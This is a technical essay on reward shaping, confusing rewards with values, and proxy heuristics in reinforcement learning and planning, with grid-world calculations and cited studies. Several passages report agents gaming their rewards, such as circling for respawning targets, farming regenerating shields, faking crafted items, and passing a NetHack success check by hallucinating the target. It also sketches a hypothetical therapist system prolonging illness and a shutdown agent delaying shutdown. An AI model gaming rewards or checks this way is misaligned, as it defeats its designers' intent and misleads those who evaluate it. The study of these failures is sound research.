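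The theorem generalises this for the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A more valuable goal does not protect against the error, because the value of the stepping stone also rises with M. The proof uses loose bounds (for β = 0.1 it requires M above 900), and the worked numbers show that the error can occur at much smaller M.

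Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. It must have some states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and others with high value that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. In the example, the agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the goal, but it can spend all its time on the stepping stone. If ε is 1 instead of 0.01, the long wait disappears and the intended cycle earns 7 per step under the same proxy, so the +1 does no harm.

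They have no general theorem for environments with these two properties, and they expect real rewards to be less tidy mixtures than their definition requires. Their applications are partly hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who are treated by resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A system rewarded for each short abstention could keep prompting short ones, because a cured patient stops coming. Another is an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

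### The same values, paid as a difference

Intermediate rewards act as hints and often help an agent learn faster, but the agent may not end up doing the task as a person would. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that faster learning can hide this problem, because the designer sees progress and does not notice that the best policy under the new reward is worse than the best policy under the old one.

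A designer can give hints and still keep the goal by using the same values in potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, with V\* as the potential, the agent receives an extra 18.63 for arriving on the stepping stone and 1.19 for going on to the goal, then loses 19.81 on returning to the common state. Shaping therefore adds nothing over a full cycle, apart from rounding. It also adds nothing while the agent stays on the stepping stone, so lingering earns its true −1 and the intended cycle its true 0.19. The agent still gets a strong signal when it first reaches the stepping stone, but it has to lose that bonus before it can earn it again.

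On the grid, each push against the wall at (5,3) now earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, or −1 in total if the agent pushes forever. Entering the goal earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is 1 more than pushing forever, the same difference as under the true reward alone.

With these accurate values, every move along a shortest route earns exactly 0 and every other move earns less. The shaped reward equals Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite later work by Knox and others showing that rewarding an agent with the optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies. In the same experiments, though, agents did poorly in a set of tasks when a learned reward only approximated the advantage. The shaping theorem may not cover such an approximation, because it need not be a difference of potentials.

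### Learning the error from people's choices

Designers often have a program infer a reward from human choices instead of writing one themselves. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to assign a reward to each state so that the clips people choose tend to have higher totals. The method assumes that the probability of choosing a clip is σ(its total reward − the other clip's total reward), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

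A person may well think past the end of the clip. Marklund and colleagues model someone who rates a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it stops. Take two clips of a single move from the same state, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The reward at the shared starting state cancels out, so this person chooses the first clip with probability

σ(V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁′))

while the reward model predicts

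σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the best fit makes these two expressions equal. The learned reward is then V\* plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. In the three-state example, the stepping stone would give a reward of 18.63 per step, against 0.38 for the intended cycle. At this degree, the goal does not have to be very valuable to produce the worst policy. With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

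*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that people do choose this way. Its agents trained on nine Atari games without seeing the score, learning from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program stood in for the human and chose by the points scored in each clip. In the others, contractors chose, and were told to judge only the outcome they could see.

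In Pong and Breakout, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Beamrider was the only game in which human choices gave better results than simulated ones. Treating stepping stones as goals doesn't explain all of the shortfall in the other games, since 5% to 10% of the human labels were plain mistakes, and Montezuma's Revenge is very sensitive to those.

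In a further experiment, a new agent was trained from scratch on the finished reward model from a successful run, which was kept frozen. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward predicted by the model rose while the game score fell sharply. Marklund and colleagues describe two of the resulting behaviours. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder it had to use to reach a key. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at him and missed, which they attribute to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching him.

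They interpret the ladder as a case of conflation, and it fits that pattern because the agent can stand on the rung indefinitely but can finish the level only once. Human foresight is a doubtful explanation, however, because Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best of several runs, and they seem to have had several runs only with the simulated annotator, which scores only what happens within the clip. They instead attribute the behavior to timing. The model's rewards matched the score well over long stretches but only roughly over short ones, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly early. When a state gets credit for points still to come, the agent is being rewarded for the state's value, even if nobody intended it.

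Persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen models. When annotators continued making comparisons during training, they could mark down a new trick as soon as it became common, provided they recognised it from a clip of under two seconds.

### Stepping stones in games

Hand-written rewards have produced the same pattern many times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, most of them told firsthand by the researchers involved.

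The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring boat would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored 20% higher on average than human players. If the targets had not reappeared, staying in the lagoon would have earned it no more points.

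In a set of battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's factions has shields that regenerate. Destroying one of its units would have ended the reward for damaging it, so agents left alive units they could have destroyed, waited for the shields to recover, and damaged them again.

Designers training agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, have little choice but to use a proxy. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition trained on the game's score instead, and they learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters.

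An agent can also collect the reward for a stepping stone without reaching it. OpenAI researchers rewarded a Minecraft agent for each item it obtained on the way to harder objectives, such as the crafting table it needs to make a pickaxe. The agent learned to click on a recipe and quickly close the inventory, which made an item appear without being crafted. The item was useless but still earned the reward, and the agent never obtained a pickaxe. A version that had first imitated the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck this way. The researchers suggest that it already had a strong habit of crafting properly, and that once an agent can reach the later rewards, fake items don't help it get them.

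Dharna and colleagues also report a case in which a better learner found a loophole that earlier ones had missed. The task was to reach a NetHack character called the Oracle, several levels down, and one agent was scored as succeeding in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. The agent had stayed on the first level, eaten a hallucinogenic mould, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the success check counted as reaching the real one.

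### How often experts misdesign rewards

People collect such accounts because they are surprising, so the accounts can't show how common the error is. Two studies of reward designers provide better evidence.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. At least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the ten papers the reviewers examined closely, eight had shaped rewards, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

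Total rewards could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of those nine gave a higher total to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. This can happen when the rewards for progress outweigh the penalty for a collision.

A second calculation found how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. For example, if arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −9, driving scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. A lighter penalty can also help with training,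 because an agent that drives badly and faces a heavy collision penalty may learn not to move. The reviewers suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the driving improves.

All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function the same way.

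Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so drinking is a stepping stone to eating. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

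With only four numbers to set, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task, and 68% overfitted their rewards to the chosen algorithm or settings. Such overfitting happens easily. In separate tests on thousands of reward functions, a function's rank under one algorithm or setting was a poor predictor of its rank under another.

The experts' accounts of their reasoning point to a cause. They typically treated a reward as a rating of how good an action is in a given state, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. A sensible rating of a drink already counts the meal that the drink makes possible, which makes it a value rather than a reward. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for having eaten, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking.

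Giving a small reward for the drink can still be a good idea. In earlier work on a version of this task with no time limit, the best-performing reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it was not hungry. Drinking while hungry therefore raised the reward by 0.04, far less than eating did. The agent could also eat repeatedly, so the goal was not a rare event, unlike in the three-state example.

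*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that trial and error is still common practice, and proposes that designers first list what they fundamentally want, then choose what to measure. Better feedback during tuning may also help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people designed rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with or without a score for how well their reward function was aligned. With the score, their final rewards produced agents that succeeded more often, and they reported a 30% lower mental workload.

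## Building the value into the agent by hand

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and build the proxy into another part of the agent. If the reward is right, the damage from a wrong proxy depends mostly on whether the agent can learn to correct it from experience.

### A first guess at the values

Q-learning, a standard learning method, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each move it changes one entry:

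Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it the agent corrects. If the designer raises every starting entry for state s by Φ(s), the bracket gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based shaping reward. This is the main step in Wiewiora's proof that raised entries and shaping rewards lead to the same updates, as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their entries for a state always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so both learners prefer the same actions. They also explore in the same way under nearly all the usual exploration rules, which depend only on the differences between actions' entries.

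Because of this equivalence, a hand-designed first guess has the same faults as shaping. If the reward at the goal is 1, γ = 0.9 and the first guess is minus the grid distance, every action at (3,3) starts at −3, far below its true value. The first push against the wall then looks like an improvement, as it did with shaping.

Wiewiora warns that starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic tasks, starting above the true values keeps the growth polynomial. The grid distance can provide such a start, because a square at grid distance d would be worth 0.9^(d−1) without a wall, and a wall can only reduce that. Every action at (3,3) then starts at 0.81. Pushing into the wall leads back to the same square, worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 after discounting, so the estimate for pushing falls below those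 for the three untried moves. The agent wastes some moves behind the wall, but experience lowers the estimates there until the way out looks best.

An accurate guess calls for slightly different initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tests V\* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, where every optimal move earns a shaped reward of 0. If the agent's value estimates also start at 0, trying an optimal action doesn't raise its estimate, so the agent can't tell it from an action it hasn't tried. Starting just below 0 solves this, because the estimate for the first optimal action the agent tries rises above the others. Slight pessimism helps here because the agent has no need to keep exploring.

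Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store their value estimates in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as "unrealistically strict", which seems too harsh for tables but fair for deep networks. A designer can't set a network's estimates one at a time, as they can in a table. They could first train the network to output the proxy, but its weights would then differ from those of a fresh network, so the same experience would change its estimates differently.

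The equivalence does survive if the designer keeps the proxy outside the network and adds the two together, V(s) = Φ(s) + N(s), where N is the network's output. The error after a move is then

r + γ[Φ(s′) + N(s′)] − Φ(s) − N(s) = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γN(s′) − N(s)

The right-hand side is the error for a network N that learns from shaped rewards, so its weights change in the same way. The network only has to learn what the proxy gets wrong.

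Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* on puzzles with exact logical rules, such as stacking blocks. Their proxies were planning heuristics, quick estimates of the number of steps left that a program calculates from a simplified version of the puzzle. They point out that even a perfect heuristic needs correcting, because it counts steps without discounting them. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor γ, a state h steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the start of the grid, eight moves from the goal, has a value of −5.70 rather than −8.

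They fix this by putting the heuristic through the same formula. The grid distance of 4 at the start becomes −3.44, and the network has to learn the remaining −2.26. It has nothing to learn on the 23 squares where the grid distance is right. Without this conversion, it would have to learn a correction on every square more than one move from the goal. The formula also turns an infinite heuristic, which marks a dead end, into a finite value of −10. Gehring and colleagues trained a relational network, which accepts any number of objects, on block puzzles with two to six objects. Its values helped a planner solve puzzles with up to 50 objects.

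### Rating the end of a search

With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, all sequences of equal length that don't reach the goal earn the same total reward. An agent using lookahead on the grid therefore chooses among them the one that ends at the smallest grid distance from the goal. From (3,3), the first four moves of the detour end at distance 3, the same distance as after pushing against the wall four times. The first five end at distance 2, so an agent that compares all 1,024 five-move sequences starts around the wall.

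The search doesn't change the rating, so on the next attempt (3,3) still scores −3 and the agent has to repeat the search. An agent with a fixed rating can therefore behave well as long as it has the resources to search, even though its proxy never improves.

During training, Gehring and colleagues' program used the puzzle's known rules to look one move ahead, then adjusted the network's value for the current state towards the result. Over repeated visits, these corrections spread backwards from the goal. The planner then used the learned values to decide which states to explore first. A planner that keeps a list of unexplored alternatives can return to them after an inaccurate value misleads it, so an error may slow it down without preventing it from finding a solution.

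### Distance as an input

If a designer gives the network the distance as an input, training determines how much that input affects the output. The network can scale it, combine it with other inputs or ignore it. This seems the safest way to use a proxy, but training can correct the proxy's errors only in situations that the other inputs allow the network to distinguish.

If the grid distance is the only input, the network has to give the same estimate to every square at the same grid distance. Five squares, including (3,3), are at grid distance 3, and their real distances are 7, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of these, 3.8. For the five squares at grid distance 4, the mean is 5.6. No matter how large the network is or how long it trains, (3,3) still looks closer to the goal than its neighbours, so the agent stays at the wall.

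If the network also receives the column and row, it can learn that the distance is misleading behind the wall, provided it has enough units to represent the correction. If it also receives a map of the walls, it could learn a correction that still works when the wall moves.

The opposite problem arises when the designer knows something the agent cannot observe. Wiewiora notes that a potential can be any function of the state, so shaping may help an agent with a restricted view of the state. For instance, the designer could calculate shaping rewards from a robot's exact position during training, even if the robot's network receives only camera images.

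### Estimating the steps that remain

Nobody can write down a simple formula for the distance from a crumpled shirt to a folded one, but a program can count the steps left at any moment in a recording of someone successfully folding a shirt. A network trained on these counts learns to estimate the steps remaining from the camera images. Unlike the grid distance, this estimate includes detours. In the grid, if the people steering the agent always took the short way round the wall, the label at (3,3) would be 7.

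In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with three billion weights to imitate recorded robot actions and predict the number of steps remaining. They then froze one copy and let another practise. The reward was the drop in the frozen copy's predicted steps after each action, which put the proxy in the reward, and an attempt counted as successful when the prediction became very small. They show that this reward equals potential-based shaping plus (1 − γ) times the demonstrators' value, the same extra term that remains when a designer forgets the discount correction. They consider this term useful because it keeps the robot near states that the demonstrators handled well.

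On a table-top task, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as much imitation data raised it only to 60%. In a peg-insertion task, the predicted number of steps remaining rose when the robot dropped the peg. But practice could not correct the frozen copy that made these predictions, and the same wrong prediction could both reward the robot and end the attempt as a success. A human operator could stop an attempt that was going badly.

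Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP that lets the estimate change. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The method has three stages:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network with 670 million weights learns to predict minus the number of steps remaining, with a large penalty for failed attempts.
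3. A program uses these predictions to judge each recorded action. If the prediction falls from 100 steps to 30 over the next 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, an advantage of 20. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program attaches the text "Advantage: positive" to the action, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive text.

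The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot performs the task, its instructions include the positive label. After each round of attempts, Amin and colleagues retrain the value network on all the data for the task, so the new attempts can correct its estimates. The network estimates how long the recorded mixture of people and earlier policies would take, which may be much longer than the best policy would need.

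On the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These are the company's own results, and other groups have had mixed success. In *ViVa* (2026), two robot policies trained by imitation succeeded in 40% and 46.7% of attempts at three tasks. RECAP succeeded in 63.3%, and in 80% with a value network adapted from a video generator. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), which tested a chess-playing robot, imitation reached 32% and the RECAP variants reached between 29% and 32%. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) also uses the method, but trains its policy only on successful attempts.

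Memorisation is one likely reason for the differences. In the chess study, a larger value network with three billion weights memorised its training attempts and was no better than chance on new ones. Such a network makes the labels useless. If it predicts the true number of remaining steps throughout a recorded attempt, its prediction falls by the number of steps taken, for example from 100 to 50 over fifty steps. Every action in the recording, including the mistakes, then has an advantage of 0.

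The program can avoid this by labelling each attempt with a value network that was not trained on it. The chess study also tried this, but it gave no gain over imitation. *SimPT* (2026) refined the labels to counter overfitting and smoothed brief fluctuations in the predictions. Its robot then plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 of 25 for standard RECAP.

Time is also an imperfect measure of progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that a slow but correct attempt takes longer to finish than a fast one from the same stage. *UniIntervene* (2026) labels the moments of a successful attempt with numbers that rise evenly from 0 to 1, and trains a "proxy value function" on them. Suppose a demonstrator on the grid moves to (3,3), pushes against the wall twice, and then goes around it in seven moves. The square gets the labels 0.11,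 0.22 and 0.33 on successive steps, even though the pushes made no progress.

Averaging over many demonstrations helps, but a network may still fit the differences between labels using the wrong cues. *UR-VC* (2026) warns that it can learn to rely on appearance, texture or movement speed. UniIntervene freezes its value network before the robot starts learning online, so later experience cannot correct such an error.

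### A network that measures the distance

The designer can also write the weights by hand instead of training them. *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (Kulvicius, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) did this for pathfinding. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) built on later work by the Kulvicius group. A neural cellular automaton stores several numbers for each square of a maze. At every step, it updates each square's numbers using their current values and those of the surrounding squares, with the same small set of weights everywhere.

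In the hand-coded version, four of the numbers describe the maze: whether the square is empty, a wall, the source or the target. Three others keep track of a flood spreading from the source, a flood spreading from the target, and the square's age, which is the number of steps since a flood reached it. The network works like this:

1. For each flood, it counts how many of the square and its four neighbours are already flooded. It adds 1 if the flood starts on that square and subtracts 6 if the square is a wall.
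2. If the result is positive, the square floods. Before the subtraction the total cannot exceed 6, so a wall never floods. Two ReLU units are enough for this test, because max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is 1 for every positive whole number x and 0 otherwise.
3. The age of every flooded square rises by 1 at each step.
4. When the two floods meet, the network marks the squares where they overlap as part of the path.
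5. It then marks any square that has a marked neighbour whose age is lower by exactly 1, and repeats this until the marks reach the source and the target.

In the last stage, the network computes 2 × (neighbour's age − own age) + neighbour's mark, where the mark is 1 or 0. For whole-number ages, the result is −1 only if the neighbour is on the path and its age is lower by 1. Three ReLU units can turn −1 into 1 and every other whole number into 0.

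On the grid with the wall, the source flood covers the start at step 1 and spreads one square per step, while the target flood does the same from the goal. They meet at step 5 in both openings, (4,1) and (4,5), which are each four moves from both the start and the goal. The ages are then 4 at the start and the goal, and fall by 1 with each move towards an opening, to 0. The marks then take four more steps to spread back to the start and the goal. The network marks all the shortest paths at once, which here cover all 22 open squares in columns 2 to 6, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing between equally good moves.

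If the target flood continued alone, it would reach each square one step later than the length of the shortest open path from the target. It would reach (3,3) at step 8 because it has to go around the wall. The weights contain a procedure for measuring distances, not the distances themselves, so the designer can move the wall without changing the weights. As long as the weights stay fixed, experience cannot correct a mistake in them. Earle and colleagues suggest using such networks as fixed parts of larger ones, or as starting weights for further training. Training could then correct a mistake, but it could also replace the procedure.

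### What training produces instead

Earle and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 random mazes of 16 × 16 squares. They showed each network the correct path and penalised the squared difference between that path and its output, so nothing in the training required a flood or an age. A blank output would already be right on about 97% of squares. They therefore scaled the scores so that a blank output gets 0% and a perfect one 100%. These are average scores for mazes that the networks had not seen:

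| Trained network | Weights | 16 × 16 mazes | 32 × 32 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automaton, 96 working numbers per square | 86,400 | 96.8% | 84.8% |
| Plain network | 16.3 million | 13.9% | 0% |
| Cellular automaton, 48 working numbers per square | 22,464 | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Cellular automaton, 96 working numbers, no diagonal neighbours | 48,000 | 97.6% | 90.3% |

The plain network scored 70.7% on the mazes it had trained on, so it had mostly memorised them. Its score of zero on the larger mazes is little evidence about learning, since its weights fit a fixed number of squares. The hand-coded network never uses diagonal neighbours, and removing them from the trained networks cut the number of weights by four ninths without harming the scores. Building the solution by hand therefore helped guide the design of the network.

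The 96.8% makes training look more reliable than it was. In another comparison, five runs with the same number of weights averaged 77.6%, with a standard deviation of 43.4 percentage points. Four runs at 97% and one at 0% would produce those figures. Changing the training mazes also helped: a cellular automaton with 152,064 weights scored 90.1% on 32 × 32 mazes, and 97.2% when a program kept replacing easy training mazes with ones that were harder for it.

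Even the successful trained networks did not run the hand-coded procedure. Earle and colleagues observed that these networks first activated all the open squares, then strengthened those between the source and the target while the rest faded. The hand-coded network proves that a cellular automaton can represent a correct method, so if a trained one of sufficient size fails, its training must be the cause. But we can't predict from it which of the possible methods training will find.

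A commenter on *Teaser*, a forum post about writing the weights of language models by hand, describes the same experience with a gridworld. The commenter wrote weights that produced the optimal policy, but gradient descent later found a very different algorithm. This was partly because the commenter had only required the right action to have the highest value, so the hand-set action values were often almost equal. The trained network's values were further apart because the separation reduced the loss, the error that training minimizes, even though it made no difference to the optimal policy. The comment gives no measurements, but the grid with the wall shows how this can happen.

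With −1 per step and no discounting, the true action values at the start are −8 for up, down and right, and −10 for left. A designer who cares only about the path could write 0.01 for the three good moves and 0 for left. The agent would choose just as well, but its squared-error loss against the true values would be about 64 for each good move and 100 for left. Training on that loss would lower the estimates and widen the gap between the good moves and left from 0.01 to 2. This would also make the policy more robust, since an error of 0.02 in one estimate could send the hand-coded agent left but would not change the trained agent's choice.

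## When an inexact value still gives a correct plan

The hand-set values of 0.01 and 0 at the start of the grid were wrong by 8 or more, but the agent that used them still took a shortest path. A greedy agent only compares values, so its plan depends only on their order.

An agent that follows ten times the real distance reaches the goal by a shortest path from every square, even though these values are wrong by 39 on average. The grid distance is wrong by only 0.75 on average (by 4 on three squares, by 2 on six and by nothing on the other 23), but an agent that follows it gets stuck at (3,3).

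Many other changes preserve the order of the ratings. A strictly increasing function always gives a larger output for a larger input, so applying one to every rating cannot reverse a comparison or create a tie. Ratings of −d, −d², and 0.9ᵈ, where d is the distance, therefore all give the same greedy plan, as does the discounted version of the distance that Gehring and colleagues use.

This freedom depends on every move having the same cost. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, give an example with five places where a greedy search takes the worse route even with the exact remaining cost from each place. One route from A to the goal E goes through B, with moves that cost 8 and 3. The other goes through C and D, with moves that cost 2, 4 and 4. The remaining cost is 3 from B and 8 from C, so the search goes to B,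 and its route costs 11 in total instead of 10.

Adding the cost of the next step solves this, since 8 + 3 is more than 2 + 8. But the ratings must then be in the same units as the costs. If every rating were ten times too large, the sums would be 8 + 30 = 38 and 2 + 80 = 82, and B would be chosen again.

### When a greedy agent is sure to arrive

*Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) gives two conditions that together guarantee that the agent reaches a goal. Each state's value is its estimated distance to a goal, so lower is better. The conditions cover every non-goal state that the agent can reach and from which a goal is still reachable.

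- Each such state has at least one neighbour with a lower rating.
- No lower-rated neighbour of such a state is a dead end, meaning a state from which the goal is out of reach.

Under the first condition the agent always has an improving move, and under the second that move never leads into a dead end. Ratings are whole numbers here, so each move lowers the rating by at least 1 and the agent can never return to an earlier state. It therefore reaches the goal in at most as many moves as the starting rating minus the lowest rating of any state.

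Flat regions fail the first condition, as pits do, because a neighbour with an equal rating does not count as an improvement. The grid distance meets this condition on 30 of the 31 non-goal squares, all except (3,3). An agent that starts on any of the nine squares directly behind the wall gets stuck at (3,3). From the six squares to the left of the two openings, in the top and bottom rows, the agent avoids getting stuck only if it breaks ties the right way.

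The grid has no dead ends, but a planning puzzle called Spanner does. An agent walks along a one-way corridor to a gate, where it must tighten some nuts, and on the way it must pick up a single-use spanner for each nut. The distance to the gate falls with every step, even when the agent passes a spanner it will need and can't go back for. An agent that always takes the best-rated move can tolerate some improving moves into dead ends, as long as they are never among the best, but an agent that accepts the first improvement it finds could take one and get stuck.

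Neither condition involves the length of the plan. In Gripper, another of the puzzles, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. Seipp and colleagues' proxy adds 8 for each ball still in A, 4 for each ball in a gripper and 1 if the robot is in B, and subtracts 2 for each ball the robot holds while in B. With four balls, the proxy starts at 32, although the shortest plan has 11 moves.

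Picking up a ball lowers the rating by 4, while driving to B with one ball lowers it by only 1. A robot that always chooses the move that lowers the rating most therefore fills both grippers and finishes in 11 moves. A robot that uses the same proxy but accepts any move that lowers the rating may carry the balls one at a time, which is also a correct plan but takes 15 moves.

Suppose the designer of the grid wrongly believes that the lower opening is blocked. They rate (4,5) at 10 and every other square by its distance to the goal through the upper opening. The agent still reaches the goal from every square. It takes the optimal 8 moves from the start, but from (3,5), beside the lower opening, it takes 9 moves instead of 5.

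Seipp and colleagues also asked how complicated such a proxy has to be. In Gripper, no weighted sum of single facts works, because the robot must drive both to B and back, and if one trip always lowers the sum, the other always raises it. Weights on pairs of facts are enough in Gripper, Spanner and two other standard puzzles. The hardest puzzle they constructed needs combinations of three facts. Dold and Helmert (2024) showed in *Higher-Dimensional Potential Heuristics* that, however large a combination is, some puzzle requires one of that size.

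### How much error a plan can absorb

On the grid, every move to another square changes the real distance to the goal by exactly 1, and a push against the wall leaves it unchanged. From a square at distance d, a good move leads to a square at distance d − 1. If every estimate is off by less than half a step, the estimate for that square is below d − ½ and the estimate for the current square is above d − ½, so the greedy plan is a shortest path from every square. If the agent cannot choose to stand still, it only has to distinguish d − 1 from d + 1, so the plan is still a shortest path when every error is less than a whole step.

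At (3,3), the grid distance is 3 and the real distance is 7. On the squares above and below, the grid distance is 4 and the real distance is 6. The errors are therefore 4 and 2, and this difference of 2 outweighs the real difference of 1, so the grid distance wrongly ranks (3,3) as closer than those two squares. If the error were 4 on every square, it would not affect the plan.

A general limit on the harm comes from Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, who slightly tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas. Suppose that every estimated value is within ε of V\*, and that the agent picks the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimated value. Let L be the largest amount of value the agent loses from any state, and let z be a state where it loses that much. The best action at z is a and leads to state x, but the agent prefers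 b, which leads to y. Since b looked at least as good, and each estimate is off by at most ε,

r(z, a) + γV\*(x) ≤ r(z, b) + γV\*(y) + 2γε

So the wrong choice itself costs at most 2γε. The agent then continues from y, where it can lose at most L more, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, or

L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

This is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. For estimates of action values, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

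In the grid, the loss can equal the bound. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, (3,3) is worth 0.531 and the squares above and below it are worth 0.590. If the estimate for (3,3) is too high by 0.0295, about 3% of the goal's reward, and the estimates for the other two squares are too low by the same amount, pushing against the wall looks as good as leaving. An agent that always chooses the wall in this tie stays forever and loses the full 0.531, which is 18 times the error in each estimate.

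Singh and Yee warn that a small loss does not necessarily mean that an agent has nearly succeeded. Fifty moves from the goal, the optimal value is only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so an agent that never arrives loses almost nothing by this measure. Neighbouring squares there also have such similar values that errors of about 0.0003 are enough to make standing still look as good as approaching. With undiscounted distances, the tolerance stays at half a step however far away the goal is.

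### Looking past the trap

The five-move lookahead that got the agent out of (3,3) is the shortest that works with the faulty proxy, because no square within four moves has a grid distance below 3. From the start, the agent needs to look six moves ahead for the detour to score better than ending at (3,3).

If the agent had to retreat n squares from the trap to reach an opening in the wall, it would have to look 2n + 1 moves ahead. A ten-square retreat would require looking 21 moves ahead, which gives about 4.4 trillion possible sequences of moves.

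Lookahead can also improve the estimates themselves. At (3,3), adding one move to the lowest estimate among the neighbours raises the estimate from 3 to 5. Using the squares three moves away instead gives 3 + 4 = 7, which is correct. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) trains heuristics with limited-horizon searches of this general kind.

A rule against revisiting a state takes much less computation than lookahead. On the grid, an agent with this rule has to leave (3,3), and it reaches the goal after a total of 8, 10 or 14 moves, depending on how it breaks ties. Researchers who test greedy policies often impose this rule, so a high success rate doesn't show that the learned ratings are free of local minima.

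Greedy best-first search keeps a list of unexplored states and always continues from the one with the smallest estimated distance to the goal. With the grid distance as its estimate, it explores 9 to 12 squares from the start before it reaches the goal, while a search that made no mistakes would explore 8. The proxy that traps a greedy agent therefore makes this search explore at most four extra squares.

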